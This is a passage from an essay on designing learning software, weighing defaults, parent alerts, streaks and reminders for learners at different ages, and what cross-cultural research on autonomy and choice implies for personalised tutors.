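Alerts to parents are the hardest case because they can work. Bergman and Chan (2021), in *Leveraging Parents through Low-Cost Technology*, tested weekly automatic alerts about missed assignments, grades and absences in middle and high schools in West Virginia. The alerts reduced course failures by 28 percent and raised class attendance by 12 percent, but did not change state test scores. These results look much better than those of the British emails to university students. A parent who asks about a missing essay is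 harder to ignore than an email.

Defaults also strongly affect participation. When Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers tested similar alerts in Washington, D.C., fewer than 1 percent of parents signed up through the usual website, but more than 90 percent stayed in when the school enrolled them automatically. Only the parents could opt out, although the alerts were about their children.

A teenager may have good reasons not to want these alerts. Her parents may punish her harshly for one bad mark, or she may be trying to deal with the problem herself. She also gets less practice at noticing a missed deadline if her father always notices it first. But a fifteen-year-old who has missed two weeks of school may be in serious trouble, and her parents are responsible for her.

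A reasonable compromise is to tell the student first, as Han and colleagues suggest for alerts to teachers. If she misses an assignment, the software could give her three days to hand it in or talk to her teacher before contacting her parents. It should show her what her parents can see, and they should see only facts a school would normally report, such as absences and missing work. What she tells an AI tutor about her worries should not go into a weekly summary. The Children's Code similarly requires services to tell children about parental controls and show them when monitoring is active (*Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*).

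The balance is different when a student may be in danger. The Department for Education wants AI products to look for signs of distress, including references to self-harm and sudden increases in night-time use, and to alert the school's safeguarding lead when necessary. A trained member of staff can then decide whether to involve the parents, which matters if the problem is at home. But working late may also trigger an alert, so whoever receives it should talk to the student before drawing conclusions.

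### University students and working adults

Nobody holds an adult's rights in trust. A university may set requirements for its degree, but it has no parental authority over how a student revises. The case for overriding adults' choices is therefore weaker than it is for children, even though adults also misjudge what they know.

Lack of time gives them a different reason to accept steering. A nurse who studies statistics for twenty minutes on the train may be happy for software to pick the exercise, because choosing one could take five of those minutes. She is delegating a decision she could make herself. A good default saves her time, and she loses little if she can change it in a few seconds.

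Some adults want more than a default. Patterson (2018), in *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, tested three software tools in an online statistics course. One let students set limits in advance on their time on distracting websites. Those who received it spent 24 percent more time on the course, earned grades 0.29 SD higher and were 40 percent more likely to finish than those without it. The other two tools, one that reminded students when they got distracted and one that let them block distracting sites while working, had no significant effect. The participants had volunteered for a study of time-management software, so other adults might not use it. Still, the result suggests that an adult who wants to be held to a plan may benefit more from a limit she sets herself than from a reminder.

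University students fall between the two groups. Most are legally adults, but they can't easily leave if they dislike their course website, and many are managing their own time for the first time. This supports offering more help in the first year than in the third, provided that students can refuse it. Working adults may also have little choice if their employer requires the course.

### A daily reminder with a streak counter

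Many learning apps combine a daily reminder with a streak counter. The count can motivate people, but it is a poor measure of practice. Someone who practises six days a week for a year will practise on about 313 days but never have a streak longer than six, while someone who does one easy exercise a day can reach 365.

A broken streak can also discourage people who are doing well. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) found that people were less likely to continue an activity when a record showed their streak as broken than when it showed it as intact, even if they had done just as much. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports that the British government is worried about game-like features that increase children's screen time. The ICO advises that badges and notifications should suit a child's age and not be excessive.

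These defaults would be defensible for voluntary or assigned practice in a subject such as maths or Spanish:

| | Age 8 | Age 15 | Age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | On, but only for practice the teacher has set | Off until she accepts an offer | On if she signed up for daily practice |
| Who gets it | A parent | The student | The learner |
| Who picks the time | Parent and child together | The student, within evening limits | The learner, starting from a suggested time |
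| Streak | None, only a count of this week's sessions | Off, with a weekly version available | On, with free days off |
| Who can change the settings | Parent or teacher | The student | The learner |

An eight-year-old does not control her evenings. If her family gets home late, a message telling her to practise can only make her feel bad about something she can't change, so the reminder should go to the adult who can. She is also less able than an older learner to see that losing a streak doesn't matter. A count such as "three sessions this week" shows her progress without taking anything away when she is ill. She can still practise making decisions by choosing between two exercises or choosing which day to take off.

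By fifteen, a student can usually understand what a reminder is for, and she needs practice at organising herself before she leaves school. The app should therefore ask her once, at a calm moment, whether she wants reminders and when. If she turns on the streak, it could count weeks in which she practised at least four times, so that one missed evening doesn't break it. If her school is in England and provides the app, and the app uses generative AI, warning her that she is about to lose the streak would conflict with the Department for Education's rule against threats of loss. The students who most need reminders may never accept them, so a teacher who sees a student falling behind could repeat the offer or agree with her on a four-week trial.

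A thirty-year-old who signs up for daily practice probably wants to practise every day, and she may not have time to go through the settings. Reminders can therefore be on by default, as long as each message has an off switch. The streak can be on by default too, because she can recognise that it is meant to bring her back and turn it off if it annoys her. If she ignores seven reminders in a row, the app should ask whether she wants them to continue, and stop sending them if she doesn't reply. When her employer pays for the course, her manager should not see the streak, because it would then serve as a daily attendance record instead of helping her keep her own promise.

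## How the balance differs between cultures

Giving learners more control as they grow up fits a common Western idea of adulthood, in which a mature person makes her own decisions. Elsewhere, people may expect a mature student to pay close attention to what her parents and teachers want. If people in some cultures care less about individual choice, software that an American student finds paternalistic might suit a Chinese student well. Psychologists disagree about whether cultures differ in this way, partly because they define "autonomy" differently.

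### Whether everyone needs autonomy

Self-determination theory holds that people everywhere need autonomy to thrive. Its critics draw on a 1991 theory by the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama that Westerners tend to see themselves as separate individuals, while people in many other cultures see themselves mainly through their relationships. *What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) argues that Westerners are therefore most motivated by what they initiate themselves, and people in those other cultures by what is initiated by a group they belong to, such as their family.

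In *Let your preference be your guide*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) compare middle-class Indians with North Americans to ask whether people everywhere base their choices on their own preferences. The question matters for personalised software, which often treats a student's choices as evidence of what she wants. If she picks accounting out of duty to her parents, the software may wrongly infer that she likes it.

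Self-determination theorists reply that their critics confuse autonomy with independence. Independence concerns who makes a decision, while autonomy concerns whether the person endorses it. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, give the example of a teenager who leaves his holiday plans to his parents. He may do so because he agrees with them, would feel guilty otherwise, or fears that they would think less of him. He depends on his parents in every case, but he is autonomous only if he agrees with them. A student could let a teacher choose her exercises for any of these reasons.

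Chen and colleagues surveyed 573 urban and rural Chinese adolescents about who made various decisions in their families and why. Those who acted for reasons they endorsed had higher well-being, whether they decided for themselves or followed their parents. Well-being was not significantly related to how often they decided alone. These results did not depend on how collectivist an adolescent's outlook was. But the survey can't show that endorsing a decision makes anyone happier, since a teenager who gets on well with her parents may be both happier and more willing to follow them.

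Studies in other countries have found similar results. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) surveyed 264 high-school students in Russia and the United States. The Russians saw their parents and teachers as more controlling than the Americans did, but in both countries students who felt that adults supported their autonomy were more motivated at school. *Can Self-Determination Theory Explain What Underlies the Productive, Satisfying Learning Experiences* reports that South Korean high-school students felt autonomous in the lessons they found most satisfying.

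This is fairly good evidence for the theorists' claim, but their definition makes the claim easier to defend. When a student does well after her mother has chosen for her, they can say that she endorsed the choice. To test the theory, researchers must measure separately whether she felt willing or pressured, as Chen and colleagues did. It would count against the theory if, in some culture, students who felt pressured did just as well as willing ones.

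Both sides can accept that some students do well when somebody else decides, and can agree with Dworkin that a student who willingly hands over a decision is not being treated paternalistically. A designer would still need to know which students are willing and who they would let decide.

### When a mother or a classmate chooses

The critics' best-known evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), which reports two experiments with American children of Asian and European descent. Hernandez and Iyengar describe both. In the first, some children chose one of six activities, while others did an activity chosen by an unfamiliar adult or by their mother. The European American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, whereas the Asian American children were most motivated, and performed best, when their mothers had chosen.

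In the second experiment, fifth graders played a maths game on a computer. One group made about six trivial choices, such as which icon to use as a playing piece. The researchers gave the other two groups the same icons, telling one that their classmates had chosen them and the other that third graders at a rival school had. European American children learned more and were more motivated when they chose for themselves than when others chose. Asian American children did best when their classmates had chosen, next best when they chose for themselves, and worst when the rival school had chosen.

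These experiments offer little support for letting software make more decisions for Asian American children. Those children did worse with strangers' choices than with their own, and an algorithm from an unknown company is probably more like a stranger than a mother. The results might support software that uses exercises chosen by a trusted teacher or the whole class, as long as the children know who chose them.

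The closest follow-up, Bao and Lam's *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), suggests that being free to choose matters less to children who feel close to the adult choosing for them. The paper reports three small studies with 162 Chinese children aged about ten or eleven. Bao and Lam also found that autonomy, in the sense of endorsing what one does, was associated with higher motivation whatever the children's relationship with their teacher. Because all the children were Chinese, the studies do not test the contrast with European Americans.

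Children from different cultures may also see the same behaviour differently. In *The Chinese Classroom Paradox*, Chinese children rated the same teacher behaviours as less controlling than American children did, and were more motivated in their teachers' classes. But in both countries, children who felt close to their teachers saw the behaviours as less controlling. A Chinese pupil who dislikes her teacher may therefore resent a locked sequence that an American pupil who likes hers would accept. Children may also stop noticing control once they are used to it, so rating a behaviour as less controlling does not prove that they would choose it.

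### A planning exercise that worked in some countries

In two influential randomised experiments on culture and online learning, Kizilcec and Cohen (2017) tested an exercise built on learners' own plans with 17,963 people enrolled in Stanford online courses. The exercise took about eight minutes, according to Stanford News' *An 8-minute exercise helps some online learners overcome obstacles* (2017). Learners wrote about two good outcomes of the course and two obstacles in their way, then wrote "if-then" plans for the obstacles, such as making coffee if they were too tired to study after work.

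For the learners as a whole, the exercise made no real difference to course completion. It raised completion in individualist countries such as the United States, by 32 percent in the first experiment and 15 percent in the second, but not in collectivist countries such as India and China. These increases are relative, so if 25 out of 100 learners would have finished without the exercise, a 32 percent increase means that 33 finish, and a 15 percent increase means that about 29 do.

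Kizilcec and Cohen's explanation is partly cultural. An if-then plan relies on a learner being able to predict and control her evening. e-Literate's *Research in Translation Cultural Limits of Self-Regulated Learning* describes how hard this is for someone whose relatives, neighbours and colleagues can all ask her to change her plans, and who does not want to refuse them. In a comparison, Indian respondents listed a median of four obstacles to getting a good grade, against three for Americans, and were more likely to think that if-then plans oversimplify real life.

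A less cultural explanation is that learners in collectivist countries faced obstacles that no plan could remove. Kizilcec told Stanford News that planning ahead does not help much when the internet is out for two or three days. The exercise also did not help people in individualist countries who lacked time or an internet connection. In those countries, it worked best for people whose obstacles were easier to overcome, such as work or family obligations, and raised their completion by 78 percent. That figure comes from a subgroup, so it is less certain than the main results.

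Researchers can't randomly assign people to countries, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of culture from the effects of income, infrastructure and other differences. The best remedy depends on which of these is responsible. If the internet connection is the problem, downloadable lessons would help more than a culturally adapted exercise. A course could also ask each learner what is likely to stop her, because her answer is a better guide to whether a plan would help than her nationality is.

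In the exercise, learners first think about outcomes and obstacles, then make if-then plans. According to e-Literate, learners in collectivist countries benefited somewhat from the first part without the second, so a designer who dropped the whole exercise in India would remove something that might help.

### What later trials found

Later trials make the benefit look less reliable even in individualist countries. *Facilitating goal setting and planning to enhance online self-regulation of learning* (2021) tested the same kind of exercise in five online courses and found no significant effect on engagement, performance or whether learners reached their goals. Planning exercises also did not raise completion in the much larger 2020 trial by Kizilcec and colleagues.

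Kizilcec had suggested that learners in collectivist countries might do better by telling friends about their progress. Li, Kizilcec and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Effects of Accountability Interventions on Environmental Educators' Engagement in MOOCs*. They randomly assigned 1,259 people on a Cornell University course to three groups. One group planned regular check-ins with someone on the course, another planned them with a friend, relative or colleague outside it, and a control group planned none.

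Neither kind of check-in increased the number of posts or completed projects overall. People asked to find a partner on the course wrote fewer comments than the control group, an average of 6.2 compared with 7.3. They may have moved their conversations to apps such as WhatsApp and WeChat. One Chinese participant felt no need for a partner because the course's WeChat group was already "rich and lively".

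Among the Americans, 57 percent of those with an outside partner completed the project, compared with 42 percent of those with a partner on the course. Among the Chinese, there was no significant difference. Li and colleagues attribute this contrast to culture, but when they directly tested whether the check-ins affected people differently in the two countries, they found no significant difference. A result that is significant in one country and not in the other can easily arise by chance, especially with only about 350 people from each. People with outside partners also did no better than those with no plan.

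A trial by Cho and others also shows that predicting people's behaviour from a cultural label is unreliable. Li and colleagues report that a message about what learners ought to do raised completion in the United States but not in China. A designer who assumed that people in collectivist countries respond more to social norms would have predicted the opposite.

### What students in different countries prefer

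Surveys find some differences between countries in what students prefer. *A Cross-Cultural Comparative Study of Language Learning Applications for Self-Regulated Language Learning* (Lo and Chang, 2026) surveyed 1,298 university students in mainland China, the UK and the United States and interviewed about 30 of them. Chinese students preferred apps that deliver content in a structured way towards preset goals. British and American students preferred flexibility and personalised feedback, and often complained of repetitive content.

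The students also had different reasons for learning a language. Chinese students prioritised careers and certificates, while the others valued personal growth and learning about another culture. This could explain much of the difference in their choice of apps, since someone who needs to pass an exam has good reason to follow a fixed syllabus in any country. Chinese students also struggled with confidence in managing their own learning, so some might want more freedom after more practice. An app could ask students about their exams and confidence instead of inferring these from their country.

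Countries can also resemble each other. Ode, Nana and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-country analysis of self-determination and continuance use intention of AI tools*, surveyed 245 postgraduates in Nigeria and 214 in the UK. In both countries, students who felt more autonomy and more connection with others were more likely to intend to keep using AI tools. They recommend AI systems that can emphasise either collaborative or individual features, depending on the culture. Offering both kinds of feature everywhere would be simpler, since both feelings mattered in both countries. The survey measured only students' intentions, not whether they kept using the tools.

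There is plenty of variation within a single country. *What Matters Most?* (2025) asked 32 Chinese university students who were learning English with AI to rank 32 statements about the support they wanted from their teachers. It then grouped students who had ranked the statements in similar ways, and found three profiles:

- **High Structure Learners** wanted teachers to guide them through the material.
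- **Comfort-Seeking Learners** wanted emotional reassurance.
- **Practice-Driven Learners** wanted technical help and regular practice.

A sample of 32 can't show how common each profile is in China, but a single "Chinese" setting would not suit some of these students. The Chinese school pupils in the survey described earlier also disagreed about when an AI maths tutor should step in.

### From a national average to one student

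Kizilcec and Cohen classified countries with scores that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from 117,000 attitude surveys of IBM employees. According to e-Literate, Hofstede found the data confusing when he looked for patterns among individuals and saw clear patterns only when he grouped the employees by nationality. The scores therefore describe countries, and a designer cannot infer what a particular student is like from a country's low score for individualism.

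On average, the Indians were 0.45 SD more sceptical of if-then plans than the Americans. This difference matters for research, but it predicts individual opinions too weakly to justify giving one student less choice than another. If opinions in both countries follow bell curves with the same spread, about a third of the Americans were more sceptical than the average Indian. If software used nationality to guess whether a person was above or below the midpoint between the two averages, it would be right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

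Nationality is also a crude measure of culture. The children in Iyengar and Lepper's experiments were all American, so a setting based on nationality would have treated both groups alike. Ethnic background would be no better, since many children would not fit their group's average. *Culture Embrained* (2017) points out that most research in cultural psychology compares East Asians with European Americans, although "non-Western" cultures differ greatly from one another. Results from China may therefore be a poor guide to students in Nigeria or Brazil.

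The same person may also respond differently in another language. *Know Culture; Nudge Better* describes an experiment that randomly assigned about 2,000 people in India to do an online work task in English or Hindi. Small payments outperformed nudges in both languages, but their advantage was about twice as large in English. This was not a learning task, but the result is a reason to doubt that one setting would suit the whole of India.

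A system that gives a student less choice because of her nationality stereotypes her, even if it is right about the average student from her country. She may never find out, because other students from there get the same version. Like software that keeps a student on easier work, the system also collects no data that could prove it wrong.

### When designers ignore culture

Giving everybody the same software does not make it neutral. Viberg, Jivet and Scheffel (2022), in *Designing Culturally Aware Learning Analytics*, warn that designers may unintentionally build their own values into a system. The if-then exercise suits people who control their own time. A goal-setting page with no way to involve anyone else reflects an assumption that students plan alone. The German critics of learning analytics ask who sets the target that feedback steers students towards, and for many students it may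 be a company in another country.

Viberg and colleagues describe five aims a designer can have: to affirm a culture's values, adapt the product to them, try to change them, bring two cultures together, or set culture aside and design for individuals. Affirming a culture can work against students who disagree with it. In a country where people expect students to defer to teachers, software that affirms this expectation may give a student no way to question the exercise she gets. Trying to change a culture can instead override the goals of students who agree with it. If designers push students who value their parents' guidance to decide alone, for the students' own good, that is strong paternalism.

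### National defaults, local design and personal settings

A company that sells a tutor in many countries could handle these differences in three ways:

| | Fixed national defaults | Local co-design | Settings each learner can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much choice she gets? | The company | Her school, with its students and teachers | The learner |
| What is the decision based on? | Her country's average | Local experience and discussion | Her own view |
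| Whom does it suit badly? | Anyone unlike the average | Students whom the school did not listen to | Students who never open the settings |
| What does it cost? | Little | Time and money at every school | A little of each learner's attention |

Fixed national defaults are reasonable for things like term dates, units of measurement and local laws, where people in a country mostly need the same thing. They are much harder to defend for deciding who picks the exercises. It is also unclear which country's default should apply to an Indian student at a British university.

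Local co-design can help a school find obstacles that national scores don't show, such as a shared computer at home or a month when many students fast. Students may also accept the software more readily if people they trust helped to set it up, as Bao and Lam's results suggest. But teachers and parents may dominate the discussion, and they might want more control than the students do. A school should therefore ask students separately, including some who rarely speak up.

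Personal settings protect a student who differs from those around her. They can also include the option to let someone else decide. This would address a possible objection from critics of self-determination theory, who might say that a page full of settings is itself a Western idea because it assumes that everyone wants to decide everything for herself. At the start of a course, the software could display the question, "Who should choose your exercises: you, your teacher or the program?" A student who prefers her teacher's judgement can then follow it willingly, while her classmate chooses for herself.

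A student's answer may not be free if her parents or teacher can see it, since she may choose the teacher out of guilt or fear. Older students' answers should therefore be private. A teacher who sets the exercises will know that a student handed over the decision, but needn't see which students kept it or why. The software should also ask again after a few weeks, when the student knows what the exercises are like.

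It is probably best for each school to design its own starting default and then ask this question of every student old enough to answer it. Nobody seems to have tested the three approaches against one another. A university with students from many countries could do so by randomly choosing half of them to receive a default based on their nationality and asking the other half what they want. If the national defaults work well, few students in the first half should change them, and that half should learn as much as the other.
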